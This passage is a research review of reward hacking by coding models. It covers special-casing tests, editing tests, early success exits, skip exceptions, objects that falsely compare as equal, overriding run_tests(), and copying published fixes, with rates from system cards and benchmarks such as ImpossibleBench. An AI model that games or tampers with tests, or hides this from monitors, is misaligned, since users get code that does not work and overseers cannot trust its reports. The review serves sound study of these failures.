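Even the early models' code is an imperfect guide to how people program. Austin and colleagues' training data contained code only where it appeared on web pages, while OpenAI trained Codex on 54 million public repositories. Tambon and colleagues also found faults that they think a human programmer would rarely make, such as Codex sorting a list when nobody had asked it to.

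The way researchers sample programs matters as well. Austin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, a setting that favours likely tokens over unlikely ones. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At 0.5 this means squaring them. Suppose a single token decides between a hardcoded program, with a probability of 1%, and a general one, with 99%. After squaring, the chance of the hardcoded program is

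0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²) ≈ 0.0001,

or 0.01%. A model that had learned the human rate exactly would then hardcode a hundred times less often than people do. The effect is smaller when the probability of a general solution is spread over many different tokens, but "very occasionally" at this temperature is compatible with a noticeably higher rate in the training text.

Models trained in 2026 have a further problem because language models wrote some of their training text. Tambon and colleagues found 113 GitHub repositories containing code from language models while looking for people to survey for their 2024 paper. Coding agents have since added much more, including the hundreds of thousands of pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Model developers don't usually publish enough detail about their training data to show how much of this code they include.

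This could raise or lower the rate. If agents hardcode less than people in the code they publish, their code would make hardcoding rarer in the training data. But newer text also includes many papers and posts about models that cheat on tests, some with full code listings. The Woodall program has been on the web since 2021, and Wichers and colleagues released code for generating hardcoded solutions to MBPP problems. A model that learns from such text could associate AI systems with hardcoding, as the model in Tan and colleagues' experiment associated Bob with Spanish. A prompt that identifies the writer as an AI assistant might then raise the rate, though no one seems to have tested this.

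Counting a model's hacks might not reveal a small amount of contamination in its training data. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 1.2% of the examples were hacks, the models almost never hacked until reward training began. This result may not carry over to pretraining, since the hacks were in fine-tuning data.

Researchers could measure much of this with pretrained models whose weights are public. They could give an older and a newer model the same 500 MBPP problems at temperature 1, then search the programs for comparisons with numbers or strings from the assertions. People would need to read the matches, since some constants belong in a correct program. Researchers could then repeat the test with one, two or three hardcoded solutions among the solved exercises in the prompt, to measure how much these examples affect hardcoding. The newer model would solve more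 of the problems and have fewer occasions to hardcode, so the fairest comparison would use only problems that neither model can solve.

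## Why can a rare habit become common when programs are selected for passing tests?

Suppose a pretrained model special-cases its tests in one program out of 2,000. Someone reading its programs at random would hardly ever see this. But benchmarks, search procedures and reward training favour programs that pass, and on a hard task almost all genuine attempts fail. Special-cased programs can then make up half or even all of those that pass, without any change in the model. Reinforcement learning also changes the model, so that it writes more programs like the ones that passed.

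### The share among passing programs

A program can pass the visible tests in three ways. Let g be the chance that a single program is a general solution, h the chance that it special-cases the tests and passes, and b the chance that it passes despite an honest mistake. The chance of passing is the sum of the three, so the special-cased share of the passing programs is

h / (g + h + b).

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use a similar ratio to study reward training. They define a hack as any wrong answer that passes, so the numerator of their "hacked share" is h + b.

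No one has measured h for a pretrained model, so the 0.0005 used here is only an illustration. The table gives the expected counts in 100,000 programs when b is zero.

| Task | g | Programs that pass | Special-cased programs among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.30 | 30,050 | 50 | 0.17% |
| Hard | 0.01 | 1,050 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Very hard | 0.0005 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Impossible | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

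The model special-cases 50 times in every row, but the special-cased share of passing programs rises 300-fold from the first row to the third because general solutions become rarer. Task difficulty alone can therefore change the hacking rate among passing programs, the measure Khalifa and colleagues prefer, by orders of magnitude. So can skill, since a weaker model has a lower g on the same task. The rate among all 100,000 programs is 0.05% in every row.

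Honest mistakes that pass the tests lower the share of passing programs that are special-cased. If b is 0.004 on the very hard task, 90% of the passing programs are wrong but only 10% are special-cased. Weaker models seem to have more of these mistakes among their passing programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed the original tests of two benchmarks and ran them on much larger test sets. Less capable models had a larger share of their passing programs fail. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the correlation and extends it to CodeContests. When Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false passes, they found errors in logic, missed edge cases and slow code, and they don't mention any special-casing.

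The size of b also varies greatly between tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small instruction-tuned coding model and found that about 15% of those that passed MBPP's original tests failed a larger set. These failures all came from about a third of the tasks, and some were correct programs that the larger set wrongly rejected. Zhang found no signs of hacking in the false passes collected during training, so b was probably far larger than h.

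### Drawing many programs

If each program independently has probability h of special-casing the tests and passing them, the chance that at least one of n programs does so is 1 − (1 − h)^n. With h = 0.0005, this is 39% for 1,000 programs and over 99% for 10,000.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect for correct-looking solutions to contest problems. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. If its chance had been 0.02% on every problem, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them. The model's chances must have been close to zero on most problems and much higher on a few.

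The rate of special-casing probably also varies between tasks, since the Woodall task is much easier to hardcode than a sorting exercise. Suppose the model special-cases 5% of the time on 1% of the tasks and never on the rest. The average is still 0.0005, but 1,000 programs per task would produce special-casing on only 1% of the tasks. The 39% is therefore the highest possible figure for that average.

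If a system stops at the first program that passes, allowing more attempts on a single task doesn't change the chance that this program is special-cased, because that chance is the same for the first attempt as for the five-hundredth. Stroebl and colleagues make the same argument about false passes in general, and conclude that more computing can't raise accuracy above the limit set by the tests.

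Across a mixture of tasks, however, the share of passing programs that are special-cased rises with the number of attempts. For 90 easy tasks and ten very hard ones from the table, the share is about 0.2% with one attempt at each. With up to 10,000 attempts at each, it is about 5%, because the model now gets a passing program on the very hard tasks as well. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern for false passes. The rate rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain.

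### A limit on one round of selection

A search procedure may also rank programs by score, as when the lookup-table compiler beat the genuine one. Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, describes a way to limit this kind of selection. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the things a person might do. Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to always choosing the top-scoring action.

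Selecting from the top-scoring fraction q of programs divides the probability of each program in that fraction by q and reduces the rest to zero. A behaviour with base frequency p can therefore reach a probability of at most p/q. With p = 0.0005 and q = 0.01, special-casing can rise to at most 5%, and only if every special-cased program scores in the top 1%. A filter that keeps all passing programs works the same way, with q equal to the share that pass. On the very hard task, q is 0.001, so the limit is 0.0005/0.001, which is the 50% in the table.

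How well the limit works depends on the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Repetition also weakens the limit. Two independent choices from the top 1% can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

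### When selection changes the model

Filtering doesn't change the model, so h, the probability of special-casing, is still 0.05% on the next task. Reinforcement learning updates the model after each batch, and the updated model generates the next batch. If each of ten updates doubled the odds of special-casing, h would rise from 0.05% to 34%.

The usual training procedure most strongly reinforces programs that pass where most others fail. Group Relative Policy Optimization calculates each program's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. If four pass, each of them gets 1, and if all eight pass, each gets 0. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a special-cased program on a task that the model always passes, but strongly reinforces it on an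 impossible task, where programs without special cases fail.

At h = 0.0005, only about one in 250 groups of eight programs would contain a special-cased one, but a training run with 100,000 groups would include about 400 such groups. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that training cannot amplify a kind of answer whose starting probability is zero. Language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice amplification depends on whether the behaviour appears during training.

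Rad and colleagues model training as natural selection among a few kinds of answer to one prompt. The correct kind that is most common at the start eventually takes over. A special-cased program that passes every time gets the same reward as a correct one, so it should count as a correct kind in this model.

Moya and colleagues give a more general condition for the hacked share to grow. Write r for that share, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the changes to the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The share grows when

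(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + r‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also moves the model from correct answers towards hacks. The second term is the push from hacks that have already earned reward, and it grows as hacks become more common.

In the simplest case, the model has a separate adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer. The first term is −1 and the second is 2r, so the share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the passing answers. With b = 0, this means h must be greater than g. Training would eliminate special-casing on the easy task and make it the dominant kind of answer where g is below 0.0005.

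Real models don't keep these scores separate, and the threshold can be lower. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, where the answers shared features, the share of hacks grew from an initial 30%, while correctness improved at first and then declined. Correctness fell throughout when hacks started at 50% and rose when they started at 10%.

A language model also uses the same parameters for every task. Code that compares the input with a number from an assertion looks much the same in each task, whereas a general sorting function is little help in computing Woodall numbers. Rewarding special-casing on hard tasks could therefore raise h on easy ones. Honest mistakes vary more from task to task, which may be one reason Zhang's false passes did not become more frequent over 400 training steps.

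### Random errors and reliable loopholes

Rad and colleagues also have a seemingly more reassuring result: their model predicts that if the tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones, training will eventually eliminate the wrong programs, and errors in the tests will only slow this down. For the CodeContests+ tests, the two acceptance rates differ by about 0.82, so by this theory training would take roughly 1.2 times as long as with perfect tests.

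But the theory treats each error as random, so the same wrong program might pass on one attempt and fail on the next. A lookup table of expected outputs passes the same visible tests every time. Even if the tests rejected 99.9% of the wrong programs a model now writes, the table would still earn the reward on every attempt, so training can make it more common.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with a simple task and checkers that made systematic errors. Depending on the pattern of errors, the model learned slowly, stopped improving or collapsed, and the overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. It also warns against relying on error rates measured before training. One checker that worked without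 a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when they came from a stronger model.

### Predictions

The selection formula predicts a higher share of special-cased programs on harder tasks. In two benchmarks, hacking did increase with difficulty. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that never hacked on the standard tasks hacked on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made three puzzle games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models hacked more often with each increase in difficulty.

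These studies don't isolate the effect of selection, though. If h is constant, hacks as a share of all runs should stay flat, as they do for the 100,000 programs in the table. The increase may have occurred because the models became more willing to hack when the task was hard. An agent that tests its drafts and revises them until one passes also selects many times within a single run, which could produce the same increase.

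Unfair tests should have the same effect as difficult problems, because they lower g by rejecting correct programs. If the model solves an easy problem 30% of the time but the tests accept only one correct solution in 1,000, g is 0.0003 and 63% of the passing programs are special-cased. The high hardcoding rate on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems fits this prediction.

Adding hidden tests should lower the share of special-cased programs if the tests help decide which programs to keep or reward. If all the general programs passed the hidden tests and 2% of the special-cased ones passed by luck, the special-cased share on the very hard task would drop from 50% to 2%. Running hidden tests only afterwards reveals some of the special-casing but doesn't train the model to stop. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the answers and their rewards can't show which accepted answers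 are wrong, so reliably reducing hacks requires some outside information about correctness.

A real change in the model's tendency should also show up on easy tasks. If training raised h a hundredfold, to 0.05, while g stayed at 0.30, the special-cased share would rise from 0.17% to 14%. Difficulty can't explain that rise, because the tasks and the success rate are the same. The cleanest comparison would therefore be to give a model the same easy tasks before and after reward training, take one program per attempt, and count how many of all the programs, including those that fail, are special-cased.

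## How often do models trained on coding rewards special-case or tamper with tests?

Published rates for reward-trained models range from below 1% to over 90%, mostly because the tasks differ. The models seldom cheat on ordinary software tasks, but they cheat in at least half of their runs on some tasks where the tests can't be passed honestly or the models can access the scoring code. No developer seems to have published results on the same easy tasks from before and after reward training, so these rates describe how models behave in particular situations and don't isolate the effect of the training.

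### The first reports from training and testing

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe hacks that appeared while the company was training one of its reasoning models. Two of them worked throughout the model's coding environments. One made the program exit with a success code before all the tests had run, and the other raised the exception that a test framework uses to skip a test. The model also found less general tricks, such as replacing a checking function with one that always returned true or reading the expected values from the test file while the program ran.

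The paper is mainly about detection and doesn't estimate how common hacks were across all of training. Its detection results suggest how many hacks a count can miss. A language model caught 95% of the two general hacks when it read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone.

In June 2025, METR reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, it found 39 cases in 128 runs (30%). METR counted any exploitation of the scoring, so these figures include stolen answers and tampering as well as special-casing.

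Besides the visible scoring code, a few tasks strongly affect RE-Bench's rate. A LessWrong post, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, describes one on which o3 hacked almost every time. The model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the resulting weights much. The scorer measures the running time and compares the weights with a reference copy, so a program can skip the training and copy the reference weights. RE-Bench has seven tasks, so if each had the same number of runs, one task on which the model always cheated would add 14 percentage points to the overall rate.

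### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Anthropic reported special-casing in its system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. The model usually tried several general solutions first, but after repeated failures it sometimes returned the values the tests expected or changed the tests to match its program's output. It often labelled the special cases in a comment. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning but did not report how often it occurred.

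User testing had missed the problem, which Anthropic attributes to its rarity in normal use. A language model used to check Claude's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts also found no reward hacking. This is limited evidence, because few of those prompts are likely to have involved coding tasks with tests to cheat on. Claude's written reasoning was also incomplete. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added a clue to multiple-choice questions, in the form of grading code that revealed an answer. When Claude switched to that answer, it never acknowledged the clue in its reasoning.

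Anthropic did publish rates a few months later, in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. They come from three kinds of test:

| Model | Hack-prone tasks, flagged by a classifier | Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, told not to hack | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% | 54% | 4% |
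| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% | 15% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 14% | 52% | 18% | 10% | 3% |

The hack-prone tasks are difficult problems from Anthropic's training data on which models had tended to hardcode or special-case. Each has a genuine solution, but the 44% comes from tasks chosen because they produced hacks. The impossible tasks imitate real user requests that can't be completed because of a bug, a missing dependency or some other obstacle. Claude works on each until it admits that it can't finish or fakes a result. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in any of the three groups.

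Of the figures here, those in the last two columns come closest to a rate during training. Sonnet 3.7 hacked in 54% of its attempts in one environment and 4% in the other, a larger difference than between any two models in the same environment. A developer who published results from only one of these environments could make the model look very prone to hacking or hardly prone at all, depending on which one they chose.

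If the classifier and hidden-test percentages have the same denominator, at least 21 of every 100 programs by Sonnet 3.7 were flagged as hacks but passed the hidden tests. That could happen if Claude had added a special case to an otherwise general program. For Sonnet 4, at least eight of every 100 programs failed the hidden tests but were not flagged. Many of these were probably honest mistakes, so the fall from 23% to 12% on hidden tests may understate how much hacking declined.

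All three Claude 4 models did better than Sonnet 3.7 on every measure. The clearest improvement was in how they responded to instructions. Telling Sonnet 3.7 not to hack made no difference, while the same instruction cut Sonnet 4's hacking rate on impossible tasks from 51% to 7%.

The original Claude 4 system card wrongly gave the rates with the instruction as 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. The correct figures were 19% and 7%, so Opus 4 had the higher rate, not Sonnet 4. Anthropic (2025) corrected the card in September, four weeks after publishing the right numbers with Opus 4.1.

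### ImpossibleBench

An outside group can't easily check Anthropic's classifier. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, doesn't need a classifier because a model can pass its altered tests only by departing from the task description.

They altered the tests in two ways. In the one-off variant, they changed one expected answer. For example, a function that counts certain integers should return 2 for a particular input, but the altered test requires 3. In the conflicting variant, they kept the original assertion and added one that contradicts it, so that the same call must return both 4 and 5, for example. Each variant has 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects.

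Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. To check the repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the official fix and an empty change against the altered tests, and removed any task where either one passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The contest problems had no standard solutions to run, so some of them may not be impossible.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only three of the 103 one-off contest problems (2.9%), and a couple of faulty alterations could account for most of those. On the conflicting repository tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. GPT-4.1, the only OpenAI model in the study that isn't a reasoning model, cheated far less. Zhong and colleagues had just 13 of its cheating runs to classify from two setups,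 which is a rate of about 2% if each setup covered all 349 tasks once.

Models with similar cheating rates cheated in different ways. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods on the conflicting repository tasks: editing the tests, special-casing them, keeping a record of earlier calls, and returning objects that falsely compare as equal. Each method made up more than 14% of the total. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. So although Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 have cheating rates only four points apart, a study that counted only special-casing would put Opus 4.1 at roughly 10% or less.

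The instructions and the setup also changed the rates a great deal:

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting contest problems, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% | not given |
| Conflicting contest problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | not given |
| Conflicting repository tasks, looser instructions | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Conflicting repository tasks, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
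| The same, with an option to flag the task and quit | 9% | 12% | a much smaller fall |

The strict instructions, which tell the model to stop and report any faulty test, lowered GPT-5's rate by only 12 points on repository tasks, far less than on contest problems. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a contradiction is probably harder to notice in a large project than in a page of assertions.

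Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero. Zhong and colleagues think most of the few remaining passes came from programs written to accept a wide range of possible tests. But hiding the tests also reduced the models' success on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved that success. This reduced cheating most for Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but did nothing to prevent special-casing.

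Letting a model submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised average cheating on the conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%. Honest success on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%. The increase in cheating fits Anthropic's description of Sonnet 3.7, which special-cased after its general solutions had failed.

The models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy repository tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat in it. This result need not contradict the idea that difficulty encourages hacking, because no honest solution can pass an impossible version, however easy the original task was, and the only difficulty left is in cheating.

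### Are the models just following the tests?

Programmers often trust a test more than a written description of what a program should do, because a bug report may be vague or out of date while a test specifies an exact result. On this view, a model that satisfies a test that contradicts the description has resolved an ambiguity, perhaps wrongly, rather than cheated.

One of the repository tasks makes this plausible. It asks the model to change the database code in Django, a web framework, to use two new option names instead of the outdated ones. The altered test requires the old name to take priority when both are present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained that the project should stay compatible with older settings, a decision programmers often make. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. GPT-5's 76% on one-off tasks could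 include many cases like this. However, OpenAI's models mainly used special-casing on those tasks, and a line that recognises one tested input is harder to defend as an interpretation of the requirements.

The objection is much weaker for the conflicting contest problems. In the main setup, the models had no tools and couldn't edit the test file. To pass two assertions that require different answers for the same input, a program has to change its answer between calls or return a value that falsely compares as equal to both, which nobody would write by accident. GPT-5 and o3 wrote such programs more than 85% of the time, even when they were told only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, and the instructions didn't mention passing them.

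GPT-5's cheating rate on repository tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9% when it could submit a message asking for human help. This suggests that the model wasn't simply confused, since it could evidently recognise that something was wrong in most of the runs where it would otherwise have cheated. But the original 54% also looks less sinister, because the strict instructions had told the model to stop while the software kept returning failed tests and prompting it for another attempt.

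Edits to the tests are harder to judge. In one example, an altered test for the machine learning library scikit-learn required a copied setting to be a different object from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion, which made it correct again, and added a comment explaining why. This broke an explicit instruction not to touch the tests, but many users would prefer it to a program changed to pass a wrong test. Since the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests, their cheating rates on ImpossibleBench are a better measure of disobedience than of deception.

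Models also cheat when the tests aren't contradictory. Zhong and colleagues ran language model monitors on successful attempts at the original tasks, with the tests visible, and read some of the attempts that the monitors flagged. Most of the attempts they read involved cheating, including special-casing and edited tests. They don't estimate how often models cheat on the original tasks.

### Attempts that earn nothing

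ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that work. A model may also try to cheat and fail, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *X-Coder*. They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on contest problems written by other language models. The models first learned from worked solutions, then through reinforcement learning in which the reward was the fraction of tests passed.

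In a manual check of 700 outputs, 60 (8.6%) contained hacks, but 59 of those failed every hidden test. The remaining one, 0.14% of the 700, passed at least one hidden test but may not have passed them all.

The 8.6% is how often the model tries something it shouldn't, and the 0.14% is how often it falsely succeeds by doing so. The 8.6% is well above the hardcoding rates of 0% to 2.1% for commercial agents on EvilGenie's sound problems. Someone using the model to write code would still have to deal with the other 59 programs, although their failures would be easy to spot.

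The failed hacks are also a little surprising, since the tests gave them no reward. The training procedure makes an attempt that passes no tests less likely if other attempts at the same problem pass some. But if every attempt fails completely, there is no difference in reward to learn from, so the procedure doesn't update the model. Useless hacks could therefore have persisted on problems that were far too hard for the model.

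Wu and colleagues had people audit 150 of the problems used for the worked solutions, and 87.3% of the expected answers were right. If the problems used for reinforcement learning had similar errors, a correct program would sometimes lose reward. A model that could see those tests would have had a reason to match the wrong answers, as the agents matched the tests on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, but the tests were hidden, so the model couldn't do this.

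### Copying the published fix

Since 2025, developers have increasingly reported another shortcut, in which the agent copies an existing fix. Training tasks for coding agents often come from bugs that an open-source project has already fixed. The developer gives the agent the project as it was before the fix and rewards it for passing the project's later tests. The agent can copy the fix if it is still accessible, for example in the project's version history, in a leftover copy of the finished program or on the web. Xiaomi calls this "solution leakage" in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on how it trained its latest models.

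Copying an existing fix differs from hardcoding or special-casing because the resulting program is usually correct and general, so hidden tests won't expose the shortcut. It counts as reward hacking because the reward was meant for working out the repair. Outside training and testing, a user might be happy for an agent to find and apply an existing fix.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that their model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, often used exposed solutions during one early training run. It did so in 12.33% of its attempts to add features to existing projects, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

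These two percentages limit how often the model could have solved tasks without copying. Copied solutions made up 42.84% of rewarded attempts, but they can't exceed the 12.33% of all attempts that used an exposed solution, so at most 28.8% of all attempts earned a reward (0.1233 / 0.4284). Genuine solutions therefore made up at most 16.5% of all attempts. The tasks were difficult, and in an initial screening a related model had failed all eight of its attempts at about 83% of them. On tasks this hard, counting only passing attempts would raise the share of copied solutions even if the model had no special preference for copying. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

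Before training, Xiaomi ran an agent to look for ways to cheat in each environment, fixed the weaknesses the agent found, and repeated this until it found no more. During training, another model examined the attempts, and any confirmed hack got no reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run.

That rate is low, but each update used 25,088 attempts (16 at each of 1,568 tasks), so a rate just under 2% would mean about 500 hacks per update. The rate includes only hacks that the examining model confirmed.

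Xiaomi's audits also found that models trained without this kind of examination, under pressure to pass more tests, increasingly caught and discarded errors, loosened the checks on input data, and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Xiaomi doesn't say how often. Some of these changes suppress checks in ways that are hard to count in agents' pull requests, because each change can look like ordinary caution.

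Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested whether released models look for published fixes even when none are available. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The models could read the project but not change it, and Gui had removed later versions from its history and blocked the network. Nearly every model tried to recover the fix at some point, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. These recovery attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks.

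On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, two MiniMax models each made such an attempt on nine tasks in at least one run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash each did so on six. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6 Flash, each did so on four, while Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on none. These counts exclude one kind of search on one task, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. MiMo's result is hard to compare with Xiaomi's figure of under 2% because Xiaomi counted confirmed hacks per attempt, while Gui's data give the share of tasks on which a model searched at least once in three runs, whether or not the search could succeed.

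Gui's definition is also fairly broad. In a few cases, the only evidence is that the model listed the source code or libraries installed on the machine, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. But he excluded routine browsing of the project's history and cases where a model remembered the fix from its training data. He doesn't describe any instruction telling the models not to look for an existing fix, so some of them may have treated it as allowed. That explanation is less convincing for at least one run, where the transcript shows DeepSeek's model guessing that it was in a benchmark and looking for the fix on that basis.

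Gui attributes the behavior to training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, and the leaks in Xiaomi's and Zhang and colleagues' environments show that the opportunity was common. But his experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show when they learned the behavior.

These searches can account for a large part of a model's score when the answers are available. According to Gui's summary of earlier work, the code editor company Cursor found that one leading model had recovered the published fix in most of the tasks it solved. The model's score fell substantially after Cursor blocked access to the version history and the web. Other audits found attempted shortcuts in most runs by several models with public weights. Cutting off the network didn't stop the attempts, but naming the forbidden sources in the instructions made them less common.

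### Newer models

Anthropic still tests its models on impossible coding tasks. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces its figures for five models:

| Model | No special instructions | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
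| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

*Reward Hacking*, a separate summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the same two rates for that model and describes them as lower than those of all earlier models.

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests that each comes from 40 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview hacked 15 times without special instructions and Opus 4.7 hacked 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, or from 15 hacks to five, is more likely to be real, but the 95% interval for the lower rate still runs from about 4% to 27%.

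Without special instructions, the newer models hacked only slightly less often than the Claude 4 models did in 2025, when the rates were 51% or 52%. With an instruction not to hack, four of the five newer models hacked more often than Opus 4.1, whose rate was 18%. Anthropic may have changed the tasks in the meantime, so this isn't good evidence that the models got worse. But it's hard to argue from these tests that a year of work on the problem produced steady progress.

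The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Across its 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, so the tasks can't explain all of the variation between models, though they explain much of the variation between studies. The developer's general approach can't fully explain it either, because one of Google's two models has a rate nearly eight times the other's. Gray Swan counts cheating in general, which includes more than special-casing or tampering with tests.

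The averages also don't show how the cheating was distributed across the 25 scenarios. If every scenario had the same number of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would have had to cheat in at least 16 scenarios to average 62.8%.

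## Does training on coding rewards create the behaviour or amplify it?

The evidence mostly suggests that training on coding rewards amplifies behaviour the model already has. Several groups measured how often a model hacked before training and found low rates, in one case fewer than one answer per thousand. Once training rewarded the hacks, they became common within a few hundred steps. But hacking stayed close to zero when researchers closed the loophole or removed a small number of cheating examples from a model's earlier training. Nearly all of these models had already been through instruction tuning, and some had been through reward training, so it is still unclear whether the first rare hacks came from human code.

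### Two descriptions of the same increase

Some evidence suggests that training on coding rewards creates the behaviour. On some tests, only reward-trained models have been caught cheating, and whether the same model learns to cheat depends on the reward. But training may instead amplify the behaviour, because pretrained models already hardcode answers occasionally, and training can only strengthen a hack the model has written at least once.

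That last point is correct, but by the same standard reinforcement learning never creates anything, including skills that nobody would credit to the original model. "Amplify" is only informative if the model hacked often enough before training for someone to notice, or at least often enough for hacks to turn up in a training run. It also matters whether those early hacks were deliberate.

Measuring how often a model special-cases tests before and after training shows how much the rate rose. Researchers also need a copy trained the same way, but without a loophole that rewards special-casing, to find out whether the reward caused the rise. They have to vary what the model learned before this training and keep the reward the same to find out where the behaviour came from.

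### From one answer in a thousand to most of them

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model, can overwrite the tests. The tasks are programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The environment checks each program by calling a function named `run_tests()`. The prompt mentions this name but doesn't tell the model that it can replace the function. If the program defines its own `run_tests()`, the environment runs that version instead, so even a wrong program can pass.

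In the first version of this experiment, from 2025, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training. The rate rose sharply after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of the model's answers to a separate set of problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct programs that also replaced the tests. A copy trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked in about 0% of its answers.

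Each step used 256 answers, so at the starting rate the model would have made roughly 18 attempts in the first 80 steps. That was apparently enough for training to amplify the behaviour, and by the end the odds of an attempt had risen about 15,000-fold.

Training amplified the hack rather than creating it, because the researchers observed the hack before they rewarded it. But the original model attempted it only about once in 1,100 answers, so to a user it would look much as if training had created the hack. Some of the early attempts may also have been innocent, since a programmer who sees the name of a test function in a prompt might well write one to test their own code.

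### Is any hack too rare to grow?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a way to study this question with little compute. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly gave extra reward if the story contained a particular word. It repeated the experiment with words that the model used more or less often before training.

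| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
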